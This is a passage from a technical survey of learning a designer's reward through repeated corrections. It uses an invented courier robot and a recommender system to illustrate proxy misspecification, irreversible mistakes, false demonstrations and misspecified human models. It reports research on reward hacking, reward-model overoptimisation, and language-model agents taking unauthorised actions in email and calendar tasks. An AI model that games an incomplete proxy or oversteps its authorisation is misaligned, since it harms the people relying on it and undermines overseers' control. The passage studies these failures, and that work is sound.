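| 1 | 0.61 | 0.21 | Stay on both | At least −0.61 | At least −0.21 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.19 | Leave both | At most −0.59 | At most −0.19 |

The agent needs seven tasks to reach this accuracy by its own search and ten to reach an ε of 0.001, while the designer needs two tasks for any ε and any number of states.

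But the designer can write down −θ* + ε only if she can already state θ*, and in that case she could tell the agent θ* directly. The 2017 model assumes she can't state it.

The designer may still be able to guess each weight to within δ. She can then use her guess in place of θ* and δ in place of ε, and after two tasks the agent only has to search within δ of her guess. This takes about log₂(1/δ) − 2 fewer tasks than searching from the start, so it saves nothing if δ is 0.25 or more. With δ = 0.1 and a target of 0.01, the total drops from seven tasks to six. If the agent trusts the range she gives, it can skip the first two tasks and needs only four.

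Knowing which weights are wrong can save more runs than knowing roughly what they should be. An agent that sees one run at a time needs 70 runs to learn ten weights to within 0.01. A designer who knows that only the noise weight is wrong can cut this to seven, even if she has no idea what that weight should be. A guess to within 0.1 on all ten weights would cut it only to 60.

Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, studied teachers whose knowledge has gaps of this kind. Theories of teaching usually assume that the teacher knows the target, how the learner represents the task, and the parameters that govern its learning. The two-task lesson relies on similar knowledge, but a bad guess about the target does limited harm. If the designer's guess is further off than she thinks, she will leave in a task where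 she expected to stay. The agent still learns something true because it relies on her choice rather than her guess.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

An agent that knows she is teaching could take a shortcut. In the two-task lesson, the payments lie equally far above and below the amount that would make her indifferent, so the agent could work out θ* exactly from their midpoint. But suppose she only has a guess of −0.55 for the noise weight and offers payments of 0.65 and 0.45. She stays for the first and leaves for the second. An agent that looks only at her choices correctly concludes that the weight is between −0.65 and −0.45, while one that takes the shortcut settles on −0.55 and stops looking, even though that number is only her guess.

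Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which of these misreadings is worse. They call a person literal if she simply pursues her reward and pedagogic if she acts to inform a robot that takes her behaviour literally. A literal robot expects a literal person, and a pedagogic robot expects a pedagogic one. Let U be the shared payoff, H₀ and R₀ the literal person and robot, and H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones. Then in any game with a shared payoff,

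U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds optimally to the person it expects. The middle step holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would. A literal robot therefore loses less than a pedagogic one when it is wrong about the person.

In their example, a robot has to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass, to show that it is fine. Suppose that the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and that the robot sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, puts the probability that the grass is forbidden at two thirds, while a pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic,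 is certain of it. If the grass is allowed and the person is in fact literal, the person will take the pavement half the time, and the pedagogic robot will then be certain, wrongly, that the grass is forbidden.

The middle step can fail if the designer responds to the robot's current behaviour without considering what it will learn from her response. The designer who used a noise bonus to steady a timid robot did this, and the robot concluded that she likes noise. The ranking therefore gives her no guarantee.

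Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations that 60 people gave in an earlier experiment. Each person moved through a grid of tiles in three colours towards a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points per tile, which makes eight possible rewards. One group scored only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. The second group more often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles.

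As predicted, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also guessed the reward slightly more often than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, although this difference was not significant. One reason is that people vary. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the literal group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of the teaching group. When the researchers simulated a population in which only 70 percent taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the whole result, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways nobody had identified.

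Giving the robot a more accurate model of people didn't help. Milli and Dragan show with a made-up set of nine observations that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring the reward behind it. In the example, one kind of behaviour is ambiguous, and it comes from people with the second of two rewards twice as often as from people with the first. The model that predicts better treats it as equally likely under both. It makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the rival model does, but gives the nine correct rewards a joint probability of 0.125, against 0.148 for the rival. (The paper prints the rival's figure with a wrong exponent, but its conclusion holds.)

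The safer default for such a loop is a robot that interprets behaviour literally and a designer who knows this. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may even be better if people can teach them more easily.

### Playing repeatedly against a learner

In related work, researchers study how a player, usually called the principal or optimizer, should act over many rounds against an agent that learns. The two have different payoffs in most of this work. The agent typically follows a no-regret rule, meaning its average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. Many such rules are also mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the principal can earn by committing to a strategy and letting the agent respond as well as it can.

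*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that a principal who doesn't know the agent's payoffs can't steer it to the Stackelberg outcome if she knows only that it uses a no-regret algorithm. She can if she also knows enough about the algorithm to infer the agent's payoffs from its moves. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies how advice about the learner's algorithm makes a good strategy easier for an optimizer to compute.

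A learner's long memory is another obstacle. A mean-based agent responds to the average of everything the principal has done, so after 1,000 rounds of one action, she needs another 1,000 of a second action to move the average halfway to the second. Reaching the Stackelberg value can therefore take a number of rounds exponential in the number of the agent's actions. In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) instead look for a strategy that no small change would improve much. Under mild conditions, their method finds one in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of the agent's actions but exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the accuracy. They prove that the exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable.

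Full knowledge doesn't make planning easy either. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) showed that no efficient algorithm can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best plan against a known mean-based learner, unless P = NP. The proof uses specially built games that grow with the number of rounds. When one side's gain is the other's loss, planning is easy, because simply responding to the learner's current move is nearly optimal. In such games, a principal can profit from the learner's predictability. In *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis calculate that a learner with a well-chosen step size can limit this profit to order √T over T rounds.

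Agents that plan ahead are harder to learn about. In *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games*, a principal who first explores and then commits can overcome the disadvantage of knowing less than the agent, if the agent considers only the current round. The result is less clear when the agent looks further ahead. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies this case, with an agent that has private information and a reward function unknown to the principal.

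### What still holds when both want the same outcome

Some of these difficulties disappear in what Mao and colleagues call the fully cooperative case, where both sides have the same reward. Suppose the principal plays her half of the best joint plan in every round. The agent's best single action is then its own half, so the pair's total loss equals the agent's regret. If the agent is no-regret, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This argument is not from the papers above, but it shows that the hardness result for general games doesn't apply when both sides share their payoffs. An agent that plans ahead also has no reason to mislead the principal, since it would lose whatever she loses.

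Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that a player who commits first can still achieve the full value of the best joint plan if the partner responds optimally. If the partner sometimes chooses badly, the pair may fall short of that value, and there may be no single commitment that is best from every starting state.

In most of these games, the learner finds out after each round what every action would have earned. That assumption fails in repeated inverse reinforcement learning because the payoff depends on θ*, which the agent doesn't know. The agent acts on its guess c + R, so until the guess is good enough, it behaves like a player with other goals, even if it has no goals of its own. None of these results shows how hard it is to plan the best series of lessons for such an agent.

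A long memory remains an obstacle whatever the payoffs are. An agent that averages over all past corrections will be slow to respond to new ones. An agent that keeps an exact candidate set is even less able to adjust, because it never restores a value it has wrongly discarded. The designer still needs to know how the agent learns, because a lesson designed for one learning rule can mislead an agent that uses another.

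The easy argument for shared payoffs also requires the principal to keep her action fixed while the agent learns, but the courier robot's designer changed hers.

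## How often to revise the reward, and how fast the agent may act

So far, the designer and the agent have had as many rounds as they needed to clear up a misunderstanding. This works if every task starts afresh. But some mistakes carry over into all later tasks, so it matters how much the agent does before the designer next revises the reward.

### When the first mistake can't be undone

In this invented example, an old hedge stands between the depot and the customer's door. The courier robot can cut through the hedge in one step or take the footpath in two. The designer loses 0.5 for every step without the hedge, but the robot doesn't know that. The table gives the true value of each route, with a reward of 1 for each step the robot spends at the door.

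| Route | Hedge still standing | Hedge already cut |
|---|---|---|
| Through the hedge | 0 | 0 |
| Footpath | 0.25 | −0.25 |

On the first day the robot cuts through the hedge and loses 0.25, so the designer corrects it. The hedge is now gone whichever way the robot goes, so the gap is the best route and a robot that takes it loses nothing. After 1,000 deliveries, the robot has one recorded mistake and a total recorded loss of 0.25. If the hedge were still standing, the designer would have been 0.25 better off every day, or 250 in all.

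Counting mistakes and adding up losses both miss this damage because they compare the agent with the best policy still available to it. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out the same flaw in other learning theory, where an agent can cause a catastrophe and still count as successful if it then does the best it still can. They instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows her own path. In the courier's case, the mentor would leave the hedge intact.

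In the basic 2017 model, the designer could save the hedge by checking the robot's proposal before the robot starts. In Amin and colleagues' version for single runs, the robot acts first and the designer takes over only after the error. A robot that plans for the worst case might spare the hedge, but only if it considers it possible that hedges matter.

Experimenting doesn't help either. Plaut and colleagues describe a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, so it needs someone it can ask.

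In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often an agent has to ask its mentor for help. They score the agent by multiplying together its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent with a 99 percent chance at every step looks good on average, but has only about a 0.004 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in an ever smaller share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

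The agent can do better under two conditions. The mentor's policy must come from a class that an agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic, and what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The share of steps in which the agent asks and the total risk it adds to the mentor's own can then both shrink to zero. The 2025 paper extends this guarantee to earning reward, but the bound on the average loss per step can shrink very slowly. If describing a situation takes ten numbers, halving the bound takes about 4 million times as many steps.

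### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

Designers usually let an agent run for a while between checks. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied what can go wrong in the meantime if the reward leaves out something the designer cares about.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). The designer's utility U(s), which takes the place of the true reward, rises with every attribute. Limited resources restrict the possible states to those with C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with every attribute. Both functions are continuous, and each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ. The designer writes a proxy that rises with J < L of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The agent then changes the state gradually, within the resource limit, so that the proxy either approaches its highest possible value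 or grows without limit.

If this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could lower one further and spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which the result is arbitrarily bad. It concerns the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have a utility of at least u, ignoring the floors. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, moving far enough in any direction either violates C(s) ≤ 0 or brings utility below u. Optimising any fixed incomplete proxy then eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. If the set isn't compact for some u, the guarantee of harm fails for at least one proxy.

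Diminishing returns are a typical cause. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The compactness condition holds if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the cost of each attribute always rises at some minimum rate.

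An example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how much utility an agent can sacrifice for a small gain in its proxy. Utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. If beauty cannot fall below 0, the agent ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Lowering that limit to −100 would add only 0.07 units of happiness and reduce total utility to about −96.

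Neth has two objections to the theorem. First, it establishes harm only if the floors are low, and they may not be. For example, an agent that starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, with a floor of 0, raises utility from 4 to 4.25. Second, the theorem's condition excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although proxies can do harm under those functions too. Neth therefore prefers conditions based on whether the best possible states leave all the unmentioned attributes at their floors.

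### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, so utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20.

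The starting state and the calculations below are not from the paper. The system starts at (1, 3, 6, 7.35), with a utility of 17.35, and its proxy is revenue plus engagement. The system takes resources from diversity and well-being in proportion to their size.

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7.35 | 4 | 17.35 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.73 | 7.01 | 6 | 18.74 |
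| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 10 | 19.95 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.35 | 4.10 | 12 | 19.45 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 14 | 15.99 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system passes very close to the best state and keeps going, because the proxy is still rising. With a floor of zero it ends at 14.14, well below where it started. Lower floors would make no difference here, because squares grow again below zero, so making an attribute negative would use up resources instead of freeing them.

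### Stopping the agent, slowing it down or restricting it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the designer step in at regular intervals. Each time, she sees how the state has changed and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off.

If nothing restricts how the agent raises the proxy, the designer gets the best guarantee by switching the agent off at once, which leaves her with no gain and no loss. However briefly the agent runs, it might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue.

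An efficient agent doesn't waste resources in this way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a state efficiently reachable if no other possible state does at least as well on the proxy while changing some attribute less and none more. The agent can still take from attributes the proxy omits, but only to raise those it includes.

The designer should then mention the J attributes with the highest sensitivities. In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value, so at the start it is 0.5 for revenue, 0.17 for engagement, 0.08 for diversity and 0.07 for well-being. Every small transfer from diversity or well-being to revenue or engagement therefore raises utility. The gain is roughly proportional to the distance moved, but the error in this estimate grows with the square of the distance, so the guarantee holds only near the current state.

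The speed condition requires the agent's top speed multiplied by the time between revisions to be smaller than the radius within which utility is sure to rise. If the designer halves the time between revisions, the agent can safely move twice as fast.

Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 3, as in the second row of the table, and each rises by 1 a week. Utility is close to its peak after two weeks, but after four weeks it is lower than at the start. A designer who checks once a month finds the system in its final state, with a utility of 14.14. If the system worked ten times as fast, a check every three days would be too late.

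Frequent revision doesn't necessarily lead to the best state. The guarantee no longer holds when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, because the designer can't include all the attributes she cares about most in her proxy. If the proxy can include two attributes, this happens when the three lowest attributes are equal. In the table's scenario, they become equal at 4.71, with a utility of 19.92. If the system took only from diversity, they would become equal at 3.92, with a utility of 19.10. The safe radius also shrinks as the sensitivities get closer, so the designer has to revise more often for smaller gains.

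Another repair is to make the agent hold every attribute the proxy omits at its current value. If the proxy is the designer's utility with those values filled in, it equals her true utility in every state the agent can reach, so maximizing it does no harm. But the gain may be small. With diversity and well-being held at 6 and 7.35, the agent can reach a utility of at most 17.82, by raising revenue from 1 to 2.24 and letting engagement fall from 3 to 2.24.

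Combining this restriction with revision leads to an optimum if U is concave and C is convex, meaning that marginal returns never increase and marginal costs never fall. At each revision, the designer mentions the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others fixed. In the example, she pairs the lowest attribute with the highest.

| Revision | Attributes in the proxy | State afterwards | Utility |
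|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revenue, well-being | (5.24, 3, 6, 5.24) | 19.49 |
| 2 | Engagement, diversity | (5.24, 4.74, 4.74, 5.24) | 19.97 |
| 3 | Revenue, engagement | (5, 5, 4.74, 5.24) | 19.99 |
| 4 | Diversity, well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

The agent can push each of these proxies to its maximum, so a late revision only delays progress.

### What the designer must see and know

To apply the speed condition, the designer has to see the current value of every attribute, including those the proxy leaves out. She also has to know how much each one currently matters to her and how many resources it takes, as well as how fast the agent can move and how far it can safely go. The agent must be efficient and must not resist revision.

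In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer objected that finding the most sensitive attributes requires the true utility function, and a designer who had that could simply give it to the agent. The objection is a little too strong, because the designer needs to know only how she would trade the attributes near the current state, which is easier than writing down her preferences for every possible world. But if the designer of the recommender system wrongly chose diversity and well-being at the start, moving a small amount of resources from revenue to well-being would lower utility by about 0.43 per unit moved.

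The attributes that matter most may also be the hardest to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard. A proxy of revenue and engagement is right at the start but becomes wrong once diversity or well-being has fallen too far, and the designer may be unable to see that fall. The four-step route to the optimum requires a measure of well-being from the first revision.

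More capable agents can make the list of attributes to check longer. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that every tool an agent uses adds at least one attribute, and so does some share of the pairs of tools. If a tenth of the pairs interact, ten tools give at least 15 attributes and 100 tools give at least 595. A designer with one check per tool then covers at most two thirds of the attributes with ten tools, and at most 17 percent with 100. The problem would be smaller if one test of the finished work could cover many pairs.

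Keeping the unmentioned attributes unchanged is no easier, because nobody has listed what the agent must protect. Some methods instead penalise general signs of change. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue a set of other rewards. An action that affects many of these rewards probably affects the true reward too. The new method adjusts the strength of the penalty during use, which allows a formal guarantee on how often the agent breaks the limit.

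Current agents often affect things they should leave alone. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 leading language models worked on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. They took unauthorised actions, such as contacting the wrong person, in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When the request was ambiguous, the rate was 38.8 percent.

Requiring the agent to keep constant every attribute the proxy doesn't mention can be the wrong aim, even if the agent does it perfectly. The same NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a growing tree whose height the proxy doesn't mention, which the agent would have to keep cutting back. The restriction therefore suits only a world in which nothing changes except through the agent.

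### Limiting the agent when less is known

A designer who can't rank her attributes may still have some idea of how wrong her proxy is. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats rewards as directions and assumes that she knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent stops optimizing the proxy as soon as going further would lower its score on any reward within that angle. Going further would still have raised most of the other possible rewards, so stopping early for safety often means giving up some true reward.

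*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also argues for limiting the agent. It considers fixed rewards that depend only on outcomes, and proves a lower bound on how much information such a reward must contain to keep a highly capable agent safe. The bound grows as outcomes become harder to attain, because the reward must identify many safe alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the reward must cover about a million outcomes. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of others, so the problem may be easier in practice.

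They also found that even a little information about the true reward can be useful if the agent stays close enough to a harmless starting policy. Continual revision might achieve more without limiting the agent so much, but Marklund and colleagues leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe.

Revision during training is already common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists updating the evaluator alongside the policy as one of three main structural defences. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this on a small language model, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. They collected new preferences and retrained the reward four times. The model exploited errors in the reward less with each round, but for most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after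 four. Restarting from the original model each round was more reliable than continuing from an earlier round's model, which often failed to recover from early exploitation.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer can recover from a bad state without restarting, because any attribute can rise again as soon as she includes it in the proxy. Even from the worst state in the first recommender table, (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), she could reach (5, 5, 5, 5) in two revisions by pairing revenue with diversity and then engagement with well-being. But if the users who left the community never come back, no later proxy can restore its well-being, so she has to revise the reward before they leave.

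## When the designer's corrections are wrong or incomplete

A designer who revises the reward in time can still give the wrong correction. The mistake bounds assume that she always shows something better than the agent's proposal, that the agent's features cover everything she cares about, and that she notices every loss above ε. The examples below are invented, and the calculations on them are not from the literature.

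### One false demonstration

After two corrections, the courier robot estimates the noise and lawn weights as (−0.56, −0.11), and the true weights (−0.6, −0.2) are still among its candidates. On the third day the street is closed again, the errand is not urgent and the grass is dry, so the task reward is zero. The robot can cross the lawn, with vector (0, 0.5), or wait, with vector (0, 0). It correctly proposes to wait, because crossing has a true reward of −0.1. But the designer has mixed up two orders and thinks a customer is waiting, so she objects and shows the robot the lawn route.

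The robot makes its usual cut and discards every lawn weight below −0.11. This permanently removes the true value, −0.2, because the robot never restores a discarded candidate. Its new guess is (−0.44, 0.13), and the positive lawn weight implies that the designer likes driving over lawns.

A false demonstration doesn't always rule out the true weights. Suppose the demonstrated route is worse than the proposal by m under the true reward, and by k under the robot's guess c. Then (θ* − c) · v = k − m, so the true weights survive if k is at least m. This happens when the robot's guess already places the demonstrated route at least as far below the proposal as the true reward does. Here k was 0.056 and m was 0.1, so the true weights were removed.

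The damage is still limited. The candidate (−0.6, −0.11) remains, and its error of 0.09 in one weight can't cause a loss above the tolerance of 0.1, so no honest correction will remove it. A second false demonstration does more harm. The next day, the penalty for mud is 0.2 per step, the robot rightly waits, and the designer demonstrates crossing the lawn again. The robot now keeps only lawn weights above 0.13. On every later day when the mud penalty is 0.1, it crosses the lawn and loses 0.15, because her honest corrections push its estimate down towards 0.13 but never below. The limit of 16 mistakes therefore no longer holds.

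The robot had enough evidence to detect the first false demonstration. On the second day, the designer objected to crossing a lawn where the penalty for mud was 0.1. Since she objects only to losses above 0.1, her lawn weight had to be below −0.1. By the same reasoning, the third day's correction puts it above 0.2. The robot missed the contradiction because its cuts keep less information than the corrections contain. If it stored the corrections themselves, it could check after each one whether any weights satisfy (θ + R) · v > ε for every correction so far. This check is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly.

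### Learning despite false demonstrations

A contradiction proves that at least one correction was false, but not which one. The simplest response is to start again. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) does this for choices in which the options differ by swaps, such as picking three parcels out of ten. If the designer takes parcel 4 when she could have swapped it for parcel 7, the learner infers that she values parcel 4 more and draws an arrow from 4 to 7. When the arrows form a loop, the choices contradict each other, and the learner erases all the arrows.

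With C false choices, the total loss is of order (C + 1)d log d, and the learner doesn't need C as an input. For ten parcels and no false choices, the proof guarantees at most 32 mistakes. Each false choice can add about 32 more, because a restart also erases what the learner got right. The method doesn't directly fit the 2017 model, where a changing task reward can reverse the order of two options without any error. Two parcels of equal value can also produce a loop when nobody has made a mistake.

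Other methods, from contextual search, let the learner keep what it has learned. In contextual search, the learner is told only whether its estimate was too high or too low. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020) discards a candidate only if the answers have contradicted it more than a set number of times. If the courier robot had allowed one contradiction, it would not have discarded the true weights on the third day. The drawback is that a single answer no longer justifies a cut, so the learner has to combine many answers to find a cut that removes only candidates over the limit.

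The learner in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates* (Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider, 2022) never discards a candidate. It gives each candidate a weight and chooses an estimate with equal weight on either side, not counting a narrow band around the estimate. After each answer, it multiplies the weights on the favoured side by 3/2 and those on the other side by 1/2. A false answer can at worst halve the weight near the truth, while every honest correction of a large error raises that weight by half. The weight near the truth can't exceed the total, which is always 1, so one false answer can cause at most about 1.7 additional errors in later honest rounds.

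The total number of errors is of order C + d log(1/ε), which is the best possible, but the running time grows exponentially with d. A second algorithm runs in polynomial time and bounds the total size of the errors instead of their number. Neither guarantee applies directly to the courier robot, which doesn't know in advance which direction a task will test.

*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* offers a method for demonstrations that are often slightly wrong. The method runs several copies of the same learner with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that do well. If the demonstrator's own losses add up to Δ over T rounds, the agent's total loss compared with the demonstrator is of order d log T + √(Δ d log T). Suppose d is 10 and the demonstrator loses 0.05 in each of 100,000 rounds, so Δ is 5,000. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 870, whereas a bound that grew in proportion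 to Δ would be about 5,100.

But this compares the agent with what the demonstrator did, not with what she should have done, so her own loss of 5,000 must be added. No method can guarantee more without further assumptions. If she demonstrates a vector of zeros for every task, her demonstrations contain no information about her preferences, and the agent's loss compared with the best option can grow without limit.

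More rounds help with any of these methods as long as the false demonstrations are few or their total loss grows slowly. If the original cuts discard the true reward function, more rounds can't bring it back.

### Errors that always point the same way

Suppose the designer listens to the robot's trips through its microphone, which exaggerates noise, so she judges every route as if her noise weight were −0.9 instead of −0.6. Her demonstrations are all consistent, and the robot learns a noise weight of −0.9. When the lawn is fenced and each step at the door earns 1.7, the robot takes the footpath, although under her true weights the footpath is worth 0.425 and the street 0.55. The loss of 0.125 is above her tolerance, but she never objects because she would have chosen the footpath too, so more rounds make the robot more certain of the wrong weight instead of correcting it.

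Perhaps she isn't mistaken and really does mind noise that much. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. The paper describes a person by a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including all her biases. For any reward, there is a planner that produces exactly the behaviour observed, such as one that ignores the reward and always behaves that way. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the agent can already predict her every action.

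Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever an agent does, some reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. If behaviour rules out no reward, that reward could be the true one, and the agent's loss could be that large.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and found three absurd explanations among the simplest.

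| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and behaves as observed | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for the rest |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed action, 0 for the rest |

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any complete explanation must contain. A sensible explanation also has to quantify the person's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives an explanation of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of what she seems to want and is very bad at getting it.

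The argument is weak because program length depends on the programming language, and because Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. The 2017 model also rules out the reversed explanation, because the agent knows part of the reward, R. A designer who always chose the worst option would pick slow deliveries whenever the task rewarded fast ones. Her normal choices would fit that explanation only if her intrinsic reward were −θ* − 2R, which changes with every task. But the agent can't use R to detect the exaggerated noise, since a constant error in judging noise looks exactly like a different θ*.

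The agent therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how well they reason that no observation can supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People must share some of them, since they often agree on who is being irrational. For the courier robot, one such assumption could be that the designer judges noise correctly when she is standing in the street. Her demonstrations from the street would reveal the microphone's effect only because somebody had decided which of her judgments to trust.

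Another option is to learn the planner separately, from tasks where the reward is known. Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate note that this attempt ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Which wrong models of the designer do no harm

An agent can use an inaccurate model of the designer if the inaccuracy doesn't affect what it learns. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies exactly when this holds for three common models. It considers whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

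| Model the agent assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice: the odds of an action rise exponentially with its value | Any behaviour in which the best actions are the most frequent | Only a wrong degree of randomness |
| Maximum entropy: the person trades reward against keeping her choices random | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |
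| Optimal choice | None | None |

The optimal-choice model can't recover the whole ranking even when it is correct. It also doesn't allow for errors, because it treats everything the designer does as best. The noisy-choice model only assumes that she chooses the best action more often than any other. This makes it safer when the designer sometimes makes mistakes, but it requires enough observations to tell which actions are most frequent.

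The 2017 algorithm tolerates more designer error than the last row suggests, because it infers only that the demonstration is better than the agent's own proposal. The robot therefore drew no false conclusion when the designer forgot the back lane. If it had concluded that the lawn route she showed was better than every other route on the map, it would have discarded her true weights. Freedman and colleagues found that a wrong assumption about which options a person considered can sometimes be catastrophic.

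A wrong discount factor causes a similar error, and nearly every model is sensitive to this mistake. Suppose the lawn is fenced and each step at the door earns 1. The street has one noisy step but gets the robot to the door a step earlier, so the designer prefers it if her noise weight is above −γ, where γ is her discount factor. With a weight of −0.6 and a discount factor of 0.9, she takes the street. A robot that assumes her discount factor is 0.5 concludes that her noise weight is above −0.5, which rules out the true weight. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. The agent must also have the right transition probabilities. Most of these results still hold if the reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of known features.

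The 2022 results treat a learned reward as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the error. Ordinary distance between rewards would be misleading, since doubling a reward moves it far away without changing any decision, and two tiny rewards can be close together but lead to opposite behaviour. Their measure removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies and compares what is left, so it is zero exactly when the rankings agree. They found that a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the reward.

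Some settings are less fragile. In the binary search described earlier, a designer who couldn't tell apart options closer than 0.1 shifted the robot's estimate by little more than 0.1, because the payments gave each choice a fixed scale and she erred only on close calls. But when the model of behaviour is wrong in a harmful way, only a better model helps, since the errors described in the 2022 analysis remain even in the limit of infinite data. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which improving the model reduced the error.

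### A feature the robot does not represent

The designer can also seem to contradict herself when she is consistent and right. Suppose children sometimes play on the lawn, and she minds the robot driving among them much more than damage to the grass. Her weight is −0.2 for an empty lawn and −0.9 for a lawn with children. The robot's only features are noise and lawn, so it can't tell the two cases apart. The table leaves out the delivery reward because it is the same on either route.

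| Day | What the robot represents | True value of street | True value of lawn | Her correction if the robot errs | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lawn | Street (0.5, 0), lawn (0, 0.5) | −0.30 | −0.10 | Lawn | Lawn weight exceeds noise weight by more than 0.2 |
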